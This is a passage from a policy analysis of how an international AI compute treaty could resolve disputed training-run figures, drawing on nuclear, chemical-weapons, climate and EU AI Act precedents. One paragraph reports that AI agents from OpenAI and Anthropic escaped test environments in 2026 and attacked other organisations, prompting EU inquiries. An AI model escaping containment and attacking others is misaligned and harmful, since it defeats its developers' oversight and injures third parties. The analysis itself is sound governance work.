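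2. If the explanation is not enough, the IAEA requests access. Iran may offer another way to settle the question, and the two sides have 14 days to agree.
3. If they fail, a joint commission of the agreement's members has 7 days to advise what Iran should do.
4. Iran has 3 days to do it.

The last three steps took at most 24 days, but the first had no deadline. The Israeli research institute INSS pointed out that only the IAEA could start the process. A government that suspected Iran had to convince the agency first, which kept hostile states from demanding inspections at will.

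The timetable's value is hard to judge because nobody seriously tested it. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two sites under a separate, older protocol that had no deadline for resolving a refusal. Iran did not admit the inspectors until August and September. The delay suggests that a deadline is worth having, though Iran might have missed one too. The members declared that the agreement set no precedent for other states, so negotiators of an AI treaty could copy its design but not claim it as a legal model.

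Twenty-four days would be acceptable for a finished training run, provided the query had frozen the records, but could be too slow for a run still in progress. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical cluster would perform another 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, a third of the threshold.

### Who has to prove what

A developer can show what a known cluster did, but nobody can directly show that no other cluster exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof and describes three responses. Inspectors concentrate on declared sites and activities, because these are limited in number and anyone can test the claims about them. They search separately for omissions. They also use compute accounting, which works because computing power is finite.

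The burden of proof should be divided. The developer should have to support its figure for the declared run because it holds the records. A state that alleges a second, undeclared run should have to give concrete grounds, such as a place and dates. If it does, the accused party should have to account for that site, but not for every other site in the country.

MIRI's draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. The accuser therefore does not have to prove intent, but the presumption does not help settle whether anyone exceeded the limit.

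The standard of proof for each step should depend on its consequences. An ordinary doubt can justify a query, and a discrepancy above the tolerance can justify an investigation. A developer should have to declare a run if it more likely than not exceeded the limit, since an unnecessary declaration does little harm. A finding that a developer lied could wreck both the company and the treaty, so it should require about 95% certainty and evidence of intent.

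Experts cannot derive these percentages from the technology. According to the War on the Rocks article, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

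Refusal of access is the hardest evidence to interpret. Baker and colleagues write that a regime can either presume that an uncooperative party has broken the main rule or make the refusal a violation in itself. The presumption is risky because states also refuse for other reasons. Harack and colleagues cite research on Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about the workings of his security apparatus to attack him.

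It is therefore fairer to treat refusal as a separate breach and count it against the party only on the question the visit would have answered. If the hypothetical developer had refused to let anyone check its utilisation, the verifier could have assumed 60%, the top of the usual range for language models. The total would then have been 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer would have had to declare the run, but the verifier would not have accused it of lying.

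### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA handled North Korea in 1993 on much the same principle. Its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea submitted its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. North Korea stated that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

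The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and the plutonium separated in a single operation should match the plutonium left in the waste. In July, the inspectors began to find that the two did not match each other or the declared history of the fuel. North Korea might therefore have separated more plutonium than it had declared.

The agency took more samples and asked for operating records. In September, North Korea allowed brief visits to two suspected waste sites. One was unrelated to nuclear work. The other was a building under military control, and the agency later received information that it had an underground level, which the visitors had not seen.

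North Korea refused a second visit because the site was military and because the IAEA had used information from another country. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubt, and that a relevant site could not be exempt from inspection just because it was military. It later offered to discuss how to ease North Korea's security concerns, so long as inspectors could still take samples.

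On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General invoked the agency's right to a special inspection, which covers places outside the routine programme. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the IAEA's board found that North Korea had not complied with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons.

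The board could reach a finding even though the agency could not tell whether any undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, because North Korea's duty to grant access did not depend on the amount. The board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium.

The finding did not get inspectors into the buildings, however. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), written after North Korea had disabled the agency's monitoring equipment, traces the verification problems back to 1993. A finding of non-compliance gives other states grounds to act, but it cannot supply the missing number, so a compute treaty has to specify what number applies when a party withholds the evidence.

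### Kyoto's replacement figures

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse-gas emissions from industrialised countries, included a way to supply missing numbers. Each country reported its own emissions, and teams of experts reviewed the reports. Under guidelines published by the UNFCCC (2012), the UN's climate-treaty body, the reviewers questioned the country, which was supposed to answer and correct any problems within set time limits.

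If part of the report was still incomplete or used an improper method, UNFCCC rules let the reviewers calculate a replacement, known as an adjustment, but only after the country had had a chance to correct the problem. The adjustment had to be conservative, so that it would not understate emissions. For the years in which the limits applied, reviewers multiplied their best estimate by a factor ranging from 1.02 for the most certain data to 1.37 for the least certain. The country could later submit a better estimate, which replaced the adjustment if the reviewers accepted it.

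This method has two advantages for a compute treaty. A country gained nothing by withholding data, because the replacement figure was likely to be higher than the true one. The reviewers also replaced only the faulty part of a report, so a dispute about one source of emissions did not put the rest of the total in doubt.

The weakness was that different teams could choose different replacements for similar faults. A draft decision, UNFCCC's *Issues relating to adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2005), asked the lead reviewers to recommend ways for teams to apply the method more consistently. Because there are only a few frontier runs a year, a compute treaty could use the same team for all of them.

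Suppose the invented treaty had copied Kyoto's method. At the first query, the disputed term was utilisation, and the only measurement came from the operator. Its 48% gives 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP before rounding, just under the limit. The operator's standard error of 10% means that the true value probably lies within about 20% of this figure. Kyoto's factor for that degree of uncertainty was 1.06, so the provisional figure would be:

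9.95 × 10^25 × 1.06 = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

This figure is above the limit, so the developer would have to declare the run while the investigation continued. But the figure is deliberately cautious and may be wrong, so it should trigger only duties that the regime can later cancel. For instance, the developer could file a confidential declaration and keep its records, but should not have to pay a fine or withdraw a product.

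### Four ways to choose the authoritative figure

A provisional figure allows time to resolve the dispute, but the regime also needs a rule for setting the figure that replaces it. The table shows four possible rules applied to the reports as they stood before the verifier took its own measurements.

| Rule | Authoritative figure | Whom it favours | Conduct it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking of sources, operator first | 9.95 × 10^25 | Whoever controls the top source | Putting pressure on that source |
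| Highest credible figure | 1.5 × 10^26, or 9.95 × 10^25 if the rival's claim is not credible | Rival states | High accusations, but also good records |
| Weighted combination | 8.3 × 10^25 | Whoever claims the smallest error | Claiming too much precision |
| Declared figure until disproved | 8.0 × 10^25 | The developer | Low declarations and slow answers |

A fixed ranking is quick and predictable, but it relies on the same source being best on every point. The operator measured its chips well but could not know which operations the treaty counted. If a developer knew that the operator's figure would prevail, it would also have a strong reason to rent from an operator it could influence.

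Taking the highest credible figure protects other states against a hidden violation. MIRI's draft applies a version of this rule to number formats, counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. In a dispute between rivals, the rule would reward exaggeration unless there were a test of credibility. If each estimate must include its working and error range, the rule mainly encourages developers to keep records that can refute bad estimates.

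A weighted combination gives more influence to more precise reports. The usual weights are the inverse squares of the standard errors:

combined figure = (A ÷ a² + B ÷ b²) ÷ (1 ÷ a² + 1 ÷ b²)

A is the developer's total, 8.0 × 10^25, with a standard error a of 0.4 × 10^25, and B is the operator's total, 9.95 × 10^25, with a standard error b of 1.0 × 10^25. The developer's report therefore gets about six times the weight of the operator's, and the combined figure is 8.3 × 10^25. This method is best for combining two honest measurements of the same quantity, but here the operator included recomputation and the developer did not, so the combined figure is not a valid estimate of either quantity.

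Accepting the declared figure until someone disproves it is the cheapest and least intrusive option, and it is close to current practice. But it gives a developer that underreports a strong incentive to prolong the dispute.

A sensible treaty would use different rules at different stages. The declared figure could stand until a discrepancy exceeded the tolerance. During the investigation, a conservative provisional figure could apply, based only on claims supported by evidence. For the final figure, the panel should use the best evidence for each term in the calculation, such as the operator's records for chips and days and a replay for operations per training step. This takes longer than choosing one of the competing figures, but it prevents a party from winning the whole dispute by controlling one source.

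None of the four rules would have uncovered the synthetic data, because the rules choose between reports and every report omitted it. The developer and the operator did not count it separately, and the rival did not know about it.

### Writing, correcting and reopening a finding

When the evidence is complete, a technical panel should examine it and settle the disputed facts. The panel should not interpret the treaty or impose penalties, because engineers lack the political or legal authority to do so.

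For inspections of exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose a final report that lists how many chips were checked, their serial numbers, any discrepancies, explanations or corrective actions, and recommendations for further review or enforcement. A finding about compute should also give the error range of each term, any dissent within the panel, and what the panel could not establish. The public version could contain only the total and the conclusion.

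The corrected figure then replaces the old one in the register, but the old one should remain visible with the date and reason for the change. Other totals may depend on the corrected figure. For example, if the developer later builds a new model from the same weights, that model's total has to start from the corrected figure. A developer that reports its own mistake before anyone asks should face no penalty, since a penalty would give it a reason to keep quiet.

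Parties should be able to reopen a finding if they bring evidence that they could not have produced earlier and could change someone's duties. A document from an employee about a second site would qualify, but a new argument about the old logs would not. Reopening is possible only if someone keeps the evidence, which for the 59 replayed segments of the invented run means up to 118 checkpoints, or about 570 terabytes.

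### The outcome of the invented dispute

The technical panel starts with the discrepancy that the replay left behind. Training took 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the sensors showed 8.3 to 9.1 × 10^25 on the rented chips. The developer had described its synthetic data only as a total, so the panel asks for the generation records. They show that an earlier model with 400 billion parameters produced 37.5 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept a tenth. At 2 operations per parameter per token:

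2 × 400 × 10^9 × 37.5 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer had generated 10 trillion of these tokens on the rented cluster and the rest on chips of its own. It had also kept hashes of the discarded outputs, so the verifier can repeat a random sample and confirm the records. The replay has meanwhile shown that the training software repeated about half of each forward pass. The panel can now account for the work:

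| Work | On the rented chips | Elsewhere | Counts under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.9 × 10^25 | None found | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | The disputed question |
| Recomputation | 1.3 × 10^25 | None found | No |
| Total | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 | |

The rented chips' total matches the operator's logs. Excluding recomputation, it is 8.7 × 10^25, in the middle of the range from the sensors. The developer's figure of 8.0 × 10^25 was also accurate for the training run alone.

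Whether the run exceeded the limit still depends on whether the synthetic data counts, which the panel cannot settle by measurement. It reports both totals, 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP without the synthetic data and 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP with it. The body with authority to interpret the treaty then rules that private synthetic data counts, including discarded samples, as it does under the European Commission's guidelines. The authoritative figure becomes 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, rounded, and the developer has to declare the run.

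The panel puts the standard error at 0.4 × 10^25 for the training and 0.3 × 10^25 for the synthetic data, which combine to 0.5 × 10^25. The unrounded total is 0.9 × 10^25 above the limit, or 1.8 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that the run exceeded the limit is about 96%. That is more than enough for a duty to declare, but it would have fallen short if the treaty had required 99%.

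The developer was therefore right about the run, the operator about the chips, and the rival state about the developer's duty to declare. The rival state's figure of 1.5 × 10^26 was still far too high, and the state reached the correct conclusion without knowing about the synthetic data. The developer receives no penalty, because the treaty did not address synthetic data when the developer made its declaration. The ruling binds everyone from now on, so a developer that leaves such data out of a later declaration cannot use the same defence.

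The finding leaves open whether there was another training site, and the rival may reopen the case if it produces new evidence of one.

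## Who has the authority to decide

In the invented dispute, a technical panel settled the facts, and another body then ruled that private synthetic data counts. The developer accepted both rulings. A less cooperative developer, or its government, would first have asked what gave either body the right to rule. The treaty's text therefore has to specify where each body's authority comes from.

### Four powers

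Resolving a dispute takes four powers:

- demanding information, such as logs or access to a site;
- finding facts, such as how many operations a run took;
- declaring a breach, which means applying the treaty's rules to those facts;
- imposing consequences, such as a fine, a halt to training or the loss of voting rights.

Engineers lack the authority to punish a state, and few governments would vote against an ally because of a utilisation figure. Dividing the powers among several bodies lets each do what it is suited to and check the others, but every handover between them creates a chance to stall.

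Existing arrangements divide the powers in very different ways:

| Arrangement | Demands information | Finds facts | Declares a breach | Imposes consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Commission, with outside experts | Commission, under court review | Commission, under court review |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | Each party, within agreed limits | Each party | Each party | Each party |
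| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA staff | IAEA staff | Board of 35 states | Mainly the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW staff, or any member through them | OPCW staff | Council of 41 states, or all members | All members, or the UN |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | A shared monitoring network | Staff supply data | Each state judges the event | All members, or the UN |
| Arbitration or a court | The tribunal | The tribunal, sometimes with experts | The tribunal | Mostly the winning state |

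### A regulator under court review

The EU's AI Act gives all four powers to the European Commission, which uses them through its AI Office. A dispute about a model's compute could go through these steps:

1. The Office talks to the provider. The European Commission calls these compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice".
2. It sends a formal request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.
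3. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. The law firm CMS, describing the draft of the detailed rules, said that this access could extend to source code, weights and the machines that host the model.
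4. If the provider never notified the Commission of a model that poses systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model anyway.
5. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply, according to *Article 101* of the Act. The reply is in writing, and the provider also has a right to see the file.
6. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union may cancel, reduce or increase it.

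Outside experts can also start the process. The Commission has recruited 60 of them for a scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60 votes. If a developer declared 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the panel believed the total was 1.2 × 10^25, the panel could send an alert, and the Commission would then decide.

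The advantage of this route over most treaties is that someone always has the authority to decide. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the Commission's decision, so its view of the figure applies until a court overturns it. One objection is that the same body investigates, judges and fines. Court review only partly answers this, because it can take years. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case, and the judgment annulling that fine became final only in 2024.

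### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The detailed rules on evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mondaq describes questions about safety, security, outside evaluations, copyright and training data, but none about the amount of compute, so nobody has yet seen how the Office would handle a disputed compute figure.

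In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments during the summer and attacked other organisations. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that it plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps not until January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

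The case has already led to a dispute over the Act's scope. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, not models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Even on this broad reading, the EU would have no authority over a model of any size that a developer trained abroad and used only inside the company. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses. A compute treaty would be most concerned with these two kinds of training runs.

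The EU also depends on other governments for access to AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a month later the Commission presented a cybersecurity plan that relied on negotiated access to American models. The Commission's AI Office is also limited by staffing, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain considers the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

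A treaty could use the EU's procedure within each member state, where courts and police can enforce a regulator's decisions. There is no equivalent of the Commission between states, and the United States and China are unlikely to create one with power over both of them.

### A commission with no arbiter

New START, the last treaty limiting long-range US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Under it, each side declared its own forces, could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and drew its own conclusions. There were no international inspectors and no judge to rule on disputes. The parties took concerns to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where their delegations met in private and could settle questions only by agreement.

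Great powers accept this arrangement because nobody can outvote them. Private talks also let a government correct a mistake without public embarrassment. Two states could set up such a commission for AI within months, and it would probably be enough for routine discrepancies, such as a miscounted batch of chips.

New START's consultative commission could not settle a dispute unless the parties agreed. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that certain converted American launchers and bombers no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. This was a dispute about counting rules, like the hypothetical one about synthetic data, and the commission never resolved it. In August 2022 Russia closed its bases to inspectors, and it later postponed a meeting of the commission. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the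 following month.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested one. Russia eventually displayed the missile and said its maximum range was 480 km. The treaty's commission discussed the dispute but reached no agreement, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Experts who find facts and a council that votes

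Under nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, experts gather the evidence and political representatives decide whether a state has broken the rules. At the IAEA, inspectors collect the evidence, and the Director General reports suspected breaches to a Board of Governors from 35 states. The board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. In 1993 it found North Korea non-compliant by 28 votes to 2, although China voted against. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

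The IAEA board can declare a breach over a great power's objection, but it can do little in response to the breach except cut off assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council, where five states have vetoes. After the board found North Korea in breach in 1993, the Security Council merely called on it to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China abstained. The board also does not control how states use its findings. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the board voted in 2025 to declare Iran in breach.

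The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar council of 41 states, and an unusual rule for challenge inspections. Any member of the convention can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a closely divided council cannot block it. The council may stop an inspection only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

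The nuclear test ban treaty has the opposite rule. An inspection needs 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so 22 states can prevent it just by not voting for it.

Governments have been reluctant to use the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections, although the rule looks almost ideal for a compute treaty. No state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. The routine verifier should therefore be able to request access to an AI site on its own initiative, so that an inspection does not depend on one government's willingness to accuse another.

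The war in Syria showed how much it matters which body has the authority to decide. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons there. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. The following year the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to give the same task to the OPCW's own staff. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty that Russia could not prevent.

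Any state with a large AI industry will object to joining a body that can outvote it. The United States and China would therefore probably reject majority voting on penalties. The objection is weaker for findings of fact, since a state can accept an unwelcome finding more easily than sanctions.

### Shared data and separate judgements

The test ban treaty leaves more of the judgement to states. It provides for a worldwide network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. An international data centre in Vienna analyses the signals and sends the raw data and its analysis to every member. The centre does not announce that a state has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves the final judgement on the nature of an event to the member states. The network operates although the treaty has never entered into force.

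This arrangement avoids a dispute over who should judge, and it gives small states data they could not collect themselves. It can also correct a hasty accusation. In August 1997, US officials suspected a Russian nuclear test near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismic records from several countries showed that the event occurred under the Kara Sea, away from the test site, and a panel advising the CIA concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion.

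Sharing data and letting each government draw its own conclusions would work less well for training runs than for explosions. Seismic waves from a large explosion cross borders whether or not the host government cooperates, but the best evidence about a training run comes from inside the data centre, and the host could cut off access to it. Without a single authoritative figure for the compute used, governments could also disagree about whether a developer has to declare a run. It would be better for someone other than the individual governments to make a ruling based on the shared data.

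### Arbitrators and courts

States can also refer a dispute to judges or arbitrators. A tribunal hears both sides, gives written reasons and is used to settling legal questions about unclear texts, such as whether "training" includes generating synthetic data. It would not have to consider the alliances of the developer's government.

Tribunals need states' consent and cannot enforce their rulings. In January 2013, the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea under a treaty that provides for compulsory arbitration. China refused to take part. The tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines in July 2016, and China has rejected the ruling ever since. The case took three and a half years, which would be far too long for a dispute about a training run, since developers would have released several new generations of models by then.

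A state can disable a court by blocking the appointment of judges. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a trade case can still appeal, but the body cannot rule on the appeal. A treaty should therefore include a default way to appoint arbitrators, such as having an outside official pick from a list chosen in advance if the parties do not.

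The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan tried to separate technical questions from legal ones. A neutral expert, who must be an engineer, settles technical differences, and a court of arbitration settles legal disputes. In 2007 a Swiss engineer ruled on India's design for the Baglihar dam. When the countries disagreed over two later projects, India asked for an expert and Pakistan for a court, and each insisted that its choice was correct. The World Bank, which has a role in the appointments, eventually let both procedures go ahead in 2022.

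The hypothetical dispute could have stalled in the same way if the developer had called the status of synthetic data a technical question about how models learn, and the rival state had called it a legal question about the meaning of "training". A treaty can prevent this by naming one person, perhaps the tribunal's president, to assign each question within a few days, with no right of appeal.

### Who rules in the proposals for AI

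The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes as one example of how such an agreement might look. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern a technical body that collects declarations and coordinates inspections. All the council's active decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other states to some of its discussions, but they would have no vote.

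If one state doubts another's report and the two cannot settle it, the accuser can ask the council to adjudicate. The council may order more monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The draft does not specify what happens if the United States and China disagree about the facts, though the consensus rule implies that the council would not act. The draft has no tie-break, no rule that keeps the accused from voting and no provision about whose figure stands in the meantime.

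The draft is much stricter before a run begins. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a disagreement at that stage stops the run. A disagreement afterwards prevents a finding. This is a sensible way to handle each side's veto, but it does not help with a run that nobody submitted for approval.

MIRI says it modelled the challenge inspections in its draft on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reversed the voting rule. Stopping an inspection takes 31 states under the convention but only one under the draft, even if that state is the suspect. MIRI partly makes up for this by having the two powers verify compliance independently, using everything the technical body learns, so each would judge for itself, as under New START. The draft also permits sabotage and military strikes, which the council reviews only afterwards.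 That review presumably needs consensus too, so neither power could lose a review of its own attack.

The technical body's independence is also fragile. The draft lets the council appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and dismiss that person at any time. It names no grounds for dismissal. In 2002, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention removed the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back. A single long term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make it safer for the Director-General to report unwelcome figures.

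War on the Rocks describes an agreement between the United States and China under which a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and request managed access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, leaving less to argue about later. But the article's description of the secretariat does not specify who declares a breach, and two rivals with joint control could easily deadlock on that decision.

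Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Under this definition, the states themselves judge compliance, and a body that rules between them would be an addition. Harack and colleagues treat the choice of institution, including whether it should be international, as a political question separate from the technical ones. Their solution includes a trusted cluster. If both governments accepted its output, there would be fewer conflicting figures to rule on.

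*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one party can gain confidence that another is keeping the rules. It covers the first two powers in detail but leaves enforcement to others. Scher and three co-authors later addressed enforcement in MIRI's draft.

### Auditors hired by the companies

A cheaper option is for each company to hire an outside auditor, as the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to do for safety. An auditor under contract can start quickly, without governments having to agree on anything first, and companies already trust accountants with secrets.

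The weakness is that the company chooses and pays its examiner. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this in a two-year experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, and many reports put emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit.

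An AI company whose training run comes close to a compute threshold would have the same reason to want a figure just below it. A treaty body could easily copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. But auditors can only find facts, so if the company disputes the result, someone else still has to declare the breach.

### Three hard cases

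Three situations show where each arrangement fails: the accused is a great power with a veto, two states report on different parts of one training run, or the experts disagree.

| Arrangement | Accused has a veto | One run in two states | Experts split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator under court review | Can act against companies in its market, but not against a state | Adds up the model's compute if foreign operators cooperate | Regulator decides and a court may annul |
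| Commission of the parties | Deadlock | Fails if one host is not a party | Each side cites its own experts |
| Secretariat and council | Council can declare a breach, but the Security Council may not act | Secretariat adds up the reports | Council chooses, perhaps along political lines |
| Shared data | Others can still draw conclusions | Each state adds up for itself | Each state picks the view it prefers |
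| Arbitrators or a court | Can rule, but cannot enforce | Binds both states if both have consented | Tribunal weighs the evidence |
| MIRI's draft | No finding | Technical body collects both reports | No finding unless both powers agree |
| Secretariat in War on the Rocks | Joint control may mean deadlock | Needs the other host's cooperation | Not settled in its description |
| Oxford report's definition | Other states judge | Each state judges | Each state judges |
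| Company-hired auditors | Can report, but cannot compel | Depends on the contract at each site | Company may prefer the milder report |

### When the accused has a veto

The usual remedy is to exclude the accused from the vote, which works in a council of 41 but not in a council of two. If China accused the United States under MIRI's draft and the United States could not vote, China would be the only judge of its own accusation. A council therefore needs enough members who have no stake in the case, or the two powers must let an outsider break ties on questions of fact.

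Another remedy is to make a ruling take effect without a vote. In the World Trade Organization, a panel's report becomes binding unless all members, including the winner of the dispute, agree to reject it. A compute treaty could apply the same rule to a panel's authoritative compute figure. The duty to declare would then follow from that figure, with no vote for a member to veto. The great powers might accept this for a confidential declaration, which would do them little harm, but they would almost certainly keep their vetoes over sanctions.

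No voting rule can make a great power comply. At most, a rule can prevent a government from blocking a finding, so that if the government ignores the finding, it has to do so openly.

### When two states report on one run

Suppose that, in the invented dispute, the rented cluster is in one country and the developer's own chips are in another. The first state reports 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving out recomputation. The second reports the 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP that the developer used to generate synthetic data. Both reports are correct and below the limit of 10^26 FLOP, but they add up to 1.09 × 10^26.

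When a model's training is split between two countries and exceeds the limit only in total, the breach can be found only by a body that receives both reports and knows they concern the same model. A secretariat could match the reports using a shared run code. A two-party commission could not if the second country had never joined, and War on the Rocks concedes that a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips. The treaty should also make one state responsible for the total, most naturally the developer's home state, and have each host state confirm its own part. Otherwise each host could truthfully say that no run on its territory exceeded the limit.

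If the hosts contradict each other, both have an interest in the outcome and neither should vote on it. The secretariat would need access to both sites. If one host refused access, the panel could replace only that host's share with a cautious estimate, as reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol did.

### When the experts disagree

The EU's rule on alerts shows the danger of asking experts for a yes or a no. No alert would be issued even if 30 of the 60 experts the EU chose for its panel voted for one. The Commission could still investigate on its own initiative, but an international secretariat might not be able to.

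It is better to ask the experts for numbers. The panel in the invented dispute might have five members who all accept the total of 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP but disagree about its uncertainty. Three put the standard error at 0.5 × 10^25 and two at 1.0 × 10^25. If the errors are normally distributed, the majority's estimate implies a 96% chance that the run exceeded the limit, and the minority's implies 82%. Both estimates are high enough to trigger a duty that applies when a breach is more likely than not, but only the majority's is high enough for a penalty that requires 95% certainty. The cautious course would be to impose the duty without the penalty.

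Any dissent within the panel should also appear in the public version of the finding. In 2019 OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. Their report left out an internal assessment that favoured a different explanation for gas cylinders found at the scene. After the assessment leaked, Russia and Syria used it to attack the whole finding. The OPCW stood by its conclusion, and its staff blamed the Syrian air force after a later investigation. If the original report had included and answered the dissent, the leak would have revealed nothing new.
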